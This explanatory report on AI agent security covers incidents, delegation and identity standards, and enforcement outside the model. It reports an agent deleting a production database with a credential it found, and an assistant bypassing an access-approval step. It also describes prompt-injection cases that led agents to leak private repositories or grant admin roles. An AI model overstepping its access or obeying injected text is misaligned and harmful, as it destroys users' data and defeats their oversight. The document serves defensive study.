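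On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a credential and found, in an unrelated file, a token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. The agent used that token to delete the volume, which held the production database.

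Two stated limits failed here. The first was the token's purpose. It was described as "for domains", just as the invoice team's reader is described as "read-only", but Railway's programming interface accepted it for every operation, including deletion. The second was a set of safety rules in the agent's instructions. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had broken, in what Crane calls a confession. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused the action, but the list does point to a problem with the rules. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Most engineers would see that the same caution applied, but a check that enforced the rule as written would have allowed the deletion.

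Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. Railway's tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project. Abdelwahab lists none limited to particular operations, apart from a separate permission system meant for third-party applications. So a token created to manage the production site's domains could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

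PocketOS's customers spent that Saturday without three months of bookings, and Crane helped them rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane had thought the backups were deleted with the volume, but Railway kept other copies offsite and recovered the database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both parties confirm this.

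Railway gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through its website, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to programs. The delay would not have stopped the agent from requesting the deletion, but it would have reduced a 30-hour crisis to an inconvenience. With a token that could change only domains, the agent could not have deleted the volume.

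### Credentials stolen from a chat agent

Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. To pass on what visitors write, it held OAuth tokens, which let one application use an account at another without the password. The tokens gave access to its customers' accounts at other services, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In August 2025 attackers stole these tokens and used them directly. The case belongs here because of what the tokens allowed, not because a model misjudged anything.

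*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for further passwords and keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two products but did not mention that anyone had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025).

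Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the most detailed account by a victim. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but the stolen credential could also read the text of its support cases. The attackers logged in on August 12, spent some days working out how the records were organized, and on August 17 copied the text in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted secrets into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. A tool for receiving enquiries probably has to create records, but it seems to have no need to export the support archive.

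An enforced limit contained the damage in one part of the same theft. The attackers also had tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues state that those tokens worked only for accounts a customer had specifically connected to Drift, so the attackers could not reach the rest of each organization's mail.

CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* describes an attack that failed against Okta but succeeded against Zscaler. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from listed network addresses, so when the attackers tried Okta's token from another address, Salesforce refused the request. Zscaler had no such restriction and lost customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. It had stopped using Drift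 in July, so its token no longer needed any access, but it left the token active until the end of August to make sure that nothing still depended on it.

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls the address restriction the most important control. Okta sells identity products, which is a reason for caution, but this control is a Salesforce setting that any customer could use. Setting it up took a lot of work, including routing all employees through a private network, and many other services have no such setting. The attackers had also entered Drift's own cloud environment to get the tokens, and requests sent from there might have come from a permitted address, in which case the restriction would not have blocked them. Okta's security chief would prefer to bind each token to the program that received it, so that a stolen copy is useless.

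According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, a similar attack began in late October 2025, when attackers stole and reused Salesforce tokens through Gainsight, another company whose software connects to its customers' accounts.

### Private code published through a public page

Anyone can open an issue (a written report or request) on a public GitHub repository (a project's store of code). That makes issues a convenient place for prompt injection. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a developer connects an agent to one public repository and several private ones through GitHub's MCP server, then asks it to look at the open issues in the public repository. In one of those issues, an attacker has asked for more information about the developer and the developer's other projects. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, collects private information and puts it into a pull request, a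 proposed change that everyone can see.

The developer's request concerned a single public repository, which implied a limit on reading the private ones, but the developer never wrote that limit down and the enforced permission covered the private repositories too. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports the researchers' view that the server's code had no flaw and that the problem lay in the architecture. A developer who checked each action could have stopped the attack, but the researchers suspected that many people choose "always allow".

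In July 2026, the security firm Noma showed nearly the same thing in a newer product, GitHub Agentic Workflows. A user describes an automated job in ordinary language, and an agent carries it out when an event in a repository triggers it. The attacker needed no account privileges and only had to open an issue in a public repository, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The agent then read a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

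SiliconANGLE calls this case, which Noma named GitLost, a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to the workflow's configuration. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma holds that no change to the code can fix the flaw. That is plausible for the injection, since the agent has to read issues to be useful. But if the workflow had been configured with a credential that covered only the public repository, a hijacked agent would have had nothing private to publish.

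*GitInject* (2026), a study of such attacks on automated workflows, explains why agents in this position have so much access. They inherit the workflow's repository token, can run shell commands and post comments, and in some configurations can start other workflows. Because they also read text from strangers, they meet all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta" before they receive any particular task.

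### An agent that recruited a stronger one

ServiceNow's software handles support tickets and other office work for large organizations, and its Now Assist agents can call on each other for help. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, tested what a user with few permissions could do with this feature. The user could create tickets but not read other people's. He set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that categorizes tickets and one that can read, create and update records.

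In one test on ServiceNow, a user wrote a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. When an administrator later asked an agent to categorize the ticket, the agent followed its instructions and enlisted a second agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket. In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role and sent records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

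ServiceNow's access rules correctly stopped the user from opening the confidential ticket. But by default, its agents run with the permissions of whoever starts the interaction, here the administrator, even if someone else wrote the text they are acting on. Each check on the agents' actions therefore passed, as it had for Hardy's compiler. ServiceNow also groups agents on the same channel into one team by default and makes them discoverable to each other, often without the customer noticing. The first agent's stated job was to categorize tickets, but its actual authority included everything its teammate could do for an administrator. Laboratory tests on agent frameworks found the same pattern, but here it came from a commercial product's defaults.

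ServiceNow told Costello that the behavior was intended, and clarified its documentation. The AI Agent Index, a catalog of agent products, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident. Costello advised putting agents with different duties into separate teams and requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send email. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents, but customers can follow this advice without it. ServiceNow patched a separate vulnerability in its agents in October 2025, and CyberScoop reports that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

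### The limit that would have been enough

For each case it is possible to name one enforced limit that would probably have prevented the outcome:

| Case | Sufficient limit | Could the customer have set it? | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A live database that the agent's sessions cannot reach | No, Replit added it afterwards | Code changes during the freeze |
| PocketOS | A token that can change only domains | Not with Railway's ordinary tokens | Broken domain settings |
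| Drift | Salesforce accepts the token only from listed addresses | Yes, with considerable work | Requests sent from Drift's own systems |
| GitHub's MCP server | Access to the public repository only | Yes | Unwanted changes to public code |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | The same, for the workflow's credential | Apparently | Misleading public comments |
| ServiceNow | Separate teams for weak and powerful agents | Yes | Misuse of the first agent's own tools |

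In four of the six cases, a mechanism to enforce the limit seems to have existed but went unused. Abdelwahab acknowledges this about Railway's narrower tokens, which people missed because the easiest route led to the broadest token. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults would have helped more here than a new mechanism.

The table also makes prevention look easier than it was, because each limit is obvious in hindsight. No single limit would have stopped all six incidents. A company that had separated its databases in response to the Replit incident would still have been exposed to the other five.

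### How far incidents can be trusted as evidence

No one knows how many agent sessions end without trouble, so incident counts cannot give a failure rate. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by Cyera, which sells security products for agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Without a figure for how much agents were used, that count could mean that such damage is common or extremely rare. Successes also rarely become public, because a permission check that stops an agent from deleting a database just leaves an error message in a log. Okta's blocked attack became public only because a large campaign gave the company a reason to search its logs and reassure its customers.

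Disclosure is also selective. CyberScoop reported that the attackers had targeted more than 700 Drift customers, nearly 40 of which had said so publicly. More than half of the companies that came forward were security companies, which are not typical. The PocketOS incident is well known because the company's founder wrote an angry post that millions of people viewed. A company that restored its data without telling the public would not appear in any list of incidents.

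Some accounts of the well-known PocketOS deletion contain errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, lists significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* describes the deletion request as unauthenticated. Railway says the request carried a valid token, which is the central problem because authentication alone would not have stopped it. The first-hand sources also have interests at stake: Crane had contacted lawyers, Railway was defending its product, and most of the researchers behind the demonstrations work for firms that sell protection.

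Several causes usually act together in these incidents. Mondaq's article lists four for PocketOS: an overpowered token, no confirmation before deletion, backups stored with the data, and no human approval for irreversible commands. The third needs qualifying because Railway had offsite copies. Other possible causes are that the agent had access to a file it did not need, and that it did not ask first, as a more careful model would have. Changing almost any one of these would have prevented or greatly reduced the harm, so there is no sensible way to say how much of it came from the missing limit.

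Among these cases, only the Drift theft allows a comparison of organizations with and without an enforced limit, and that comparison covers just two companies, Okta and Zscaler, which also differ in other ways. A much better study could be done, because the same attackers targeted hundreds of organizations within the same few weeks, some with address restrictions or narrow tokens and some without. Salesforce's logs should record what the attackers took from each, but the study would need data from the many customers that have not disclosed anything.

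## Proving which agent is acting, and for whom

A service can give its callers different permissions only if it can tell them apart. When thieves used Drift's tokens, Salesforce could check that the tokens were valid but not that Drift was sending them. Railway likewise could not tell from PocketOS's token that an AI agent was using it.

An identifier is a name or number that distinguishes one thing from another, such as "reader", a session number or the fingerprint that CrewAI assigns to each agent. Anyone who can write a request can usually copy an identifier into it. An authenticated identity adds evidence that an impostor cannot produce. In Lampson's message system, the operating system wrote the sender's number. Between computers on a network, the evidence is usually a signature on the message, which the sender creates with a secret private key and the recipient verifies with the matching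 public key. If the executor in Lazer and colleagues' tests had required the reviewer's signature, the outsider's forged approval would have failed.

### Borrowed, shared and separate identities

An agent can use the user's own credential, share a service account (an account for programs rather than people) with other agents, or have its own identity and act on the user's behalf. The choice determines what a service and its log can show:

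| Arrangement | Whom the service sees | What the log leaves out | Who loses access if the company cancels the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the user's credential | The user | That an agent acted | The agent and the user |
| Agents share a service account | The account | Which agent acted, and for whom | Every agent on the account |
| The agent has its own identity and acts for the user | The agent and the user | Neither party | That agent |

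An agent that uses the user's credential is impersonating the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines impersonation as one party receiving another's rights in some context and becoming indistinguishable from that party within it. With delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity and the service knows that it represents the user. Impersonation is simpler because the service needs no concept of an agent, and the credential can still have a narrow scope or a short life. But if someone disputes a payment made under impersonation, nobody can tell from the log whether the user or the agent made it.

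Shared accounts hide even more about who is behind an action. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes an employee who asks a company assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account, the log records only that account, not who requested or approved the access.

Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named human owner and a documented purpose. It advises keeping that identity across tasks instead of creating a new one for each, and letting extra permissions expire when the work ends. Each log entry should include the agent, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the user it acted for, and a number that links the agent's call to its effects in other systems. Microsoft warns that an investigation can stall even with complete logs if nobody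 decided whose authority the agent was using.

### Following one payment

Suppose an accounts manager asks the invoice team to settle the week's invoices, and the payer needs to send one payment. The company wants the bank to know that the payer is acting and that it is acting for the manager. Several existing standards each supply part of the proof:

| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | What it proves |
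|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Facts about a machine and a process | A signed identity document | Which registered program is running |
| OAuth | A user's consent | An access token | An authorization server granted the listed access |
| Token exchange | The user's token and the agent's | A token naming both | The server allowed the agent to act for the user |
| Mutual TLS or DPoP | A token and a private key | A connection or signed proof tied to the token | The sender holds the key |

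SPIFFE is a set of standards that programs use to identify themselves to each other. Each program has a name formatted like a web address and receives a signed document containing that name. According to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, verification covers both the machine and the process running on it.

The company first registers the payer along with properties its process should have, such as the operating system account it runs under. When the payer requests its identity document, a helper program on the machine queries the operating system about the requesting process and compares the result with the registration, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes. If they match, the helper gives the payer the document. The payer never supplies its own name, so a prompt cannot change the result.

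The invoice team's three agents run in one process, so SPIFFE would give them one identity. To give the payer its own identity, the developer would have to run it as a separate process and keep its private key away from the other two agents. Even then, the document would identify only the program, so a payer whose model had read and followed an attacker's instructions would still have the same identity.

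**The manager grants access.** OAuth separates the service that holds the resource (the resource server) from the authorization server, which issues tokens. The manager signs in, perhaps through OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's standard for establishing a person's identity, and consents to what the invoice program may do. The authorization server issues an access token, which can specify a scope (the permitted operations), an expiry time and an audience (the service meant to accept it). An ordinary access token is still a bearer token, so the service can tell from it what someone granted but not who is presenting it.

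**The payer exchanges the token.** It sends the authorization server the manager's token, as the "subject token", and its own, as the "actor token". It also names the bank as the target and asks for permission to create payments. If the company's policy allows this, the server returns a new token with contents such as these:

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The accounts manager | The person the payment is for |
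| act | The payer, and nested inside it the coordinator | The current actor and an earlier one |
| aud | The bank | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | Create payments | The permitted operation |
| exp | Five minutes from now | When the token stops working |
| cnf | A fingerprint of the payer's certificate | The key the sender must hold |

This works only if the bank trusts the company's authorization server. If the payer sends no actor token, the server can only issue an impersonation token, which names the manager alone. If the payer sends both tokens, the server can name both the manager and the payer, but it doesn't have to. The manager's token can also list who may act for the manager, which lets the server refuse an exchange by an unlisted agent such as the reader.

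An exchange does not link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the manager's token does not automatically cancel the payer's. This is one reason to make the payer's token expire quickly. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the server does not authenticate the program requesting an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

**The payer proves that the token is its own.** In TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, usually only the server presents a certificate, which is a signed document that links a name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes how the authorization server can put a fingerprint of the client's certificate in the token. The bank checks this fingerprint against the certificate used for the connection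 and rejects the request if they don't match.

DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues specify in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, does a similar job without client certificates. The client signs a small proof for each request with its private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. The proof covers the request's method and web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the access token. The bank can also supply an unpredictable value for the client to include, which prevents an attacker from preparing proofs in advance for later use.

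Neither method protects against an attacker who controls the program holding the key, because malicious code inside the client can get proofs signed just as the client can. *Delegation Without Trust* reports the same limit in its authorization broker, which accepted a stolen token if the thief could also present the victim's workload identity. In the Drift theft, the attackers might have reached the keys as well as the tokens.

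DPoP's signature also doesn't cover the request body, which would normally contain the payment's amount and account number. TLS protects those details in transit, but the proof doesn't show that anyone approved them.

### How far the record of actors can be trusted

The nested "act" field can record who passed the task to whom, but the standard by Jones and colleagues treats earlier actors as "informational only". The bank must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. It can refuse a payment because the payer is not allowed to make it, but not because the coordinator was involved.

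The standard leaves the detailed validation of each token to the implementation. Suppose a compromised program pairs a token from one task with an actor token from another. If the server checks that each token is valid but not that the two belong together, it could issue a token with a genuine signature that records a handover that never took place.

Engineers are trying to close this gap through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating an actor chain over several exchanges. They propose six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether the chain is verified or only declared.

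*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses inconsistent records by using separate fields for the registered application, the person authorizing the action and the party carrying it out. For the invoice team, these are the invoice program, the manager and the payer. Without separate fields, a service may have to guess the actor from the application's registration. Both proposals are drafts by individual contributors, and the April version of McGuinness's draft expired on November 1, 2026. A company that needs a verifiable delegation chain today has to rely on its own conventions.

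### Dantuluri and Sundi's comparison of standards

Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards against the eight requirements they had used to score agent frameworks. The two not yet discussed here, macaroons and Biscuit, are token formats that let a holder narrow a permission before passing it on.

| Standard | R1: traceable to a person | R2: only narrows | R3: holder-bound | R4: short-lived | R5: keys change | R6: revocable | R7: audit log | R8: outside the model |
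|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | partial | no | no | yes | no | partial | partial | no |
| OAuth 2.1 | partial | partial | no | yes | no | partial | partial | yes |
| Token exchange | yes | partial | no | yes | no | no | partial | no |
| SPIFFE | partial | no | yes | yes | yes | partial | no | no |
| Mutual TLS | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| DPoP | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
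| Macaroons | yes | yes | partial | partial | no | partial | no | yes |
| Biscuit | yes | yes | partial | partial | no | partial | partial | yes |
| MCP authorization | partial | no | partial | yes | no | no | partial | partial |

Dantuluri and Sundi based these marks on their own reading of the specifications, not on measurements, and they invite readers to challenge individual cells. The "yes" for token exchange under R1 seems generous, since the server doesn't have to name the agent and the list of earlier actors is only informational. They write that none of the standards requires decisions to happen outside the model, so a "yes" under R8 means that a standard can support such a design. A company could use OAuth correctly and still let the model decide which calls to make with the token.

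No standard meets all eight requirements, and changing a few cells would not affect this main result. Token exchange and the two narrowing formats trace authority to a person, while SPIFFE, mutual TLS and DPoP tie credentials to a program. A developer therefore has to combine several of them. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard recipe for issuing a short-lived token at each handover between agents, with each token narrower than the last, bound to its holder and checked by a component outside the model.

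### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July 28 revision, applies OAuth to tool servers. Many developers will encounter these rules before any others, since the protocol's development kits get more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Authorization is optional, though, and the rules cover only servers reached over HTTP. A server that runs locally and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, which is a form of ambient authority.

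Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant that a user has asked to fetch a presentation from the company's file store:

1. The assistant contacts the file store without a token. The file store refuses and points to a document that names the authorization server it trusts.
2. The assistant identifies itself to that authorization server, often with the web address of a file describing the application.
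3. The user signs in and consents. The assistant's request names the file store as the token's audience.
4. The assistant receives a token and sends it with every request. The file store must reject any token issued for another service.
5. If the assistant tries something outside the token's scope, the file store refuses and names the missing permission. The assistant can then ask for a broader token.

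The audience check stops a malicious tool server from reusing a token at a different server. Fett and colleagues argue that audience restriction has proved too cumbersome for many systems and that binding tokens to their holder is more robust. MCP's core rules use audience restriction with bearer tokens, so a thief can still use a stolen token at its intended server until the token expires.

The July revision also requires a client to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies the server. One MCP client often deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them may trick the client into attributing a response to the wrong server (Tigera, *MCP's Auth Hardening*). Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and notes that none is a new concept in authorization.

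These rules identify an application and a user more reliably than they identify an agent. According to Dissanayaka, the descriptive file identifies a client without prior enrollment but does not authenticate a particular agent instance. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that if the client receives responses at an address on the user's own machine, the file cannot by itself prevent another program from impersonating the client. If the assistant gives part of its job to a sub-agent that uses the same token, the file store cannot distinguish the sub-agent's requests from the assistant's.

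Permissions can also build up over a session. When a client asks for a broader token, it combines the new permissions with those it requested earlier, to keep the access it still needs. The procedure has no step for giving up permissions, so a long-running agent may end up with every permission that any of its tasks required.

A tool server must not forward the client's token to another service. If the payer reaches the bank through an MCP server, that server must obtain its own token for the bank. This limits where a token can be sent, but the bank may then see only the MCP server, not the manager or the payer. Token exchange can identify both to the bank if the company sets it up.

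An optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), declared stable in 2026, lets an organization's identity provider (the system that manages its sign-ins) grant access to MCP servers centrally. Employees get access to the approved servers when they first log in, without consenting to each one separately.

Many servers fall well short of the specification. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. The survey predates the July revision, but the revision does not fix servers whose developers ignored the earlier specification.

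### Agent cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google created, lets agents from different organizations find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must include the agent's name, description, version, skills and the addresses where others can reach it, but authentication requirements and signatures are optional. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents cooperate based on "declared capabilities", without access to each other's plans or tools.

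A card is therefore more like a role label than a permission. The invoice team's reader agent could publish a card that lists "read invoices" as its only skill and still hold the shared credential for sending payments.

Signing an agent's card lets a recipient detect changes to it. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the AG2 agent framework, explains that someone who alters a card could redirect calls to another host, remove an authentication requirement or advertise capabilities the agent lacks. The signer puts the card into a standard form before signing it, so that differences in spacing or field order do not matter.

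AG2 leaves signing and checking off unless the developer turns them on. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, version 1.0 of the protocol says that cards may carry signatures and that clients should verify any that are present. An attacker who can alter a card can also delete its signature, so a client that verifies signatures only when it finds them is not protected. Clients need a rule about which agents must have signed cards and whose keys they accept. A valid signature still shows only who published the card, not whether the description is true.

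### The right agent and the wrong payment

Vuppala became interested in the subject after a test of an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. In the design Vuppala recommends, the assistant's credential can only check access, and a separate service grants access after a recorded approval. The application can tell the assistant from an administrator, so it can refuse the assistant. Biometric Update reports that proposed agent identity principles from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly separate the component that decides what to attempt from the one that decides what to allow.

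Knowing an agent's identity is less helpful on its own when the agent is allowed to take the action in question. A credential can establish what a client may access without proving that anyone authorized a specific later action, as an O'Reilly article on delegation between agents points out. The article promotes its author's own protocol for proving that authorization, but the distinction doesn't depend on the protocol. Dissanayaka makes the same point about consent, which OAuth collects once, perhaps hundreds of calls before the action that matters.

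Suppose the reader agent again passes on the attacker's account number from the small print. The payer agent exchanges the manager's token and proves that it holds the right key. The bank confirms that the token is unexpired and has the correct audience, and that the actor has permission to create payments. Even a token restricted to that one invoice would not prevent a payment to the attacker if the company filled in the account number from the reader agent's report.

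The reader does not appear in the chain of actors, because it supplied information and not authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends keeping two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content behind an action came from. With only the record of authority, the bank's log would correctly show that the payer sent the money on the manager's behalf, but it would omit the reader.

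## Checking every action outside the model

Giving each agent its own identity lets a system apply different rules to the agent that reads and the agent that makes payments. The enforcement point, which is ordinary code outside the model, applies those rules to each tool call.

### How a check works

Suppose small print on an invoice has led the reader's model to output a call to the payment tool. The enforcement point handles the call in five steps:

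1. It intercepts the call. The agents' program sends every tool call to the enforcement point, which is the only component that holds the bank credential. If the program kept a copy, its code could contact the bank directly and avoid the check.
2. It identifies the principal. The program that runs the agents marks the call as the reader's, or the reader's process proves its identity with a key. A name that the model wrote into the call doesn't count.
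3. It evaluates a policy, which is a set of rules about tools, their arguments and the context. The context can include the user's request, the time and what the agent has already read.
4. It allows or refuses the call. After a refusal it can return an explanation to the agent, ask a person or end the run.
5. It records the call and the decision, whether or not the call went through.

Surapani and colleagues describe a call by seven elements that bear on the decision: the chain of principals behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of where its content came from. Many simple policies use only the operation, the target and the arguments. A policy for the reader could be as short as this:

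```
allow list_files  when folder == "invoices"
allow read_file   when folder == "invoices"
                  and name matches "[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\.pdf"
allow report      when recipient == "coordinator"
refuse everything else
```

No rule mentions payments, so the last line denies them. The file name pattern does not allow slashes, so the reader cannot use a crafted path to reach files outside the folder.

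This policy does nothing about a wrong account number in the reader's report, since reporting is the reader's job. The payer's policy is a better place to catch it:

```
allow pay  when account == supplier_records[supplier].account
           and amount <= 5000
refuse everything else
```

Now the payment to the attacker fails, because the account number from the small print doesn't match the company's own record. But the rule works only if that record is correct. The developer's access matrix lets the coordinator change supplier records, so an attacker who can mislead the coordinator could change the record first and then request the payment. A change of account number therefore needs its own check, such as a person's approval.

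### Where the check can sit

| Location | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The tool, the arguments, the agent that made the call and the conversation behind it | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| Tool gateway | The tool, the arguments and the caller's credential | Tools built into the agent, and often the conversation |
| Operating system sandbox | Files, processes and network connections, whichever program uses them | The meaning of a permitted connection |
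| Service that owns the data | The exact request and the current state of the data | Why the agent made the request, and what it did elsewhere |

A check in the framework has the most context, but it may share a process with the component it is supposed to restrain. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four ran file access control and input processing at the same privilege level. An attacker who gets code running at that level can presumably change or skip the check.

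A tool gateway is a separate server that receives tool calls and forwards the permitted ones. It can protect an existing agent without changes to the agent's code. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a rule system that can run either as a gateway or inside the agent's program. They warn that the gateway version cannot protect built-in tools, because calls to those tools never pass through it.

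Checks made by the service that owns the data also apply to callers unrelated to the agent's program. For example, Salesforce refused Okta's stolen token because the request came from an unlisted address. The bank can apply a daily limit to every payment, whoever sends it, but it could not apply the payer's rule about account numbers because it has no access to the supplier records.

Agents that operate a web browser are harder to check because their tools are clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks would specify almost nothing about their effects. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that checks the web requests the browser sends, because those requests show what an action does regardless of which button or key produced it.

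### Why a shell defeats a list of blocked tools

Suppose the developer removes the reader's payment tool but lets it keep a shell, perhaps for converting file formats. The reader can still send a payment request straight to the bank from the shell, using the shared credential. If the developer forbids the usual command for sending web requests, the reader can send them with a few lines of Python. A shell can run any installed program and write new ones, so a list of forbidden commands will probably always have gaps. OpenCode's Plan mode had this problem when it removed the editing tool but kept the shell.

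The operating system can close the gap because every program needs the kernel, the central part of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. Programs make these requests through system calls. In Pirch and colleagues' comparison, the model corresponds to an untrusted user, the agent's tools to system calls, and the runtime (the program that runs the agent) to the kernel. A sandbox for the reader could make the invoice folder read-only, leave out the bank credential and block all network connections except one to the tool gateway. The reader could still run any command in the shell, but none could change an invoice or reach the bank.

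Some products, including Docker Sandbox and Nvidia's NemoClaw, put a complete agent inside such a sandbox. This saves the developer from adding protection to each of the agent's features, but Pirch and colleagues found badly placed file checks in four agents, including NemoClaw.

A sandbox has little ability to distinguish good uses of an allowed action from bad ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email. An agent that has followed injected text can use that permission to send confidential data in a plausible message. In the invoice team, a sandbox could block the reader's access to the bank, but the payer needs that access, and only a rule about suppliers and accounts can separate its good payments from its bad ones.

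### Progent: rules that change with the task

Progent's rules look much like the reader's policy. Each one allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and can specify what happens after a refusal. Progent checks the "forbid" rules for a tool first and then the "allow" rules, and refuses any call that matches none.

A fixed policy is awkward for tasks whose steps become clear only as the agent works. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to find that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires more tools. One of those recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, which would also require another tool.

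Progent has a language model draft the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary code then classifies each proposal. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and otherwise an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically. In the example, restricting Slack messages to the user's own account is a narrowing. Adding a tool for sending email is an expansion, which takes effect only with approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if an attacker has fooled the model that proposes the changes.

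The main evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Policy | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updated, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

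Task success stayed about the same in the main, automatic setting. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The reduction was smaller for stronger models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The 1.0% figure is good evidence for the rules but weak evidence for the guarantee, because that setting approved every expansion. This in effect disabled the guarantee, so the result depended on the policy-writing model seldom granting what the attacker wanted. Shi and colleagues chose the setting to represent a careless user. They also tried injecting text aimed at the policy-writing model, which raised attack success only slightly.

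Progent's checks are simple comparisons, so most of its overhead probably comes from the policy-writing model. Progent calls that model once at the start, again after each tool call to check whether the policy might need changing, and once more if it might. The human effort looks modest, since only 6% of the updates were expansions.

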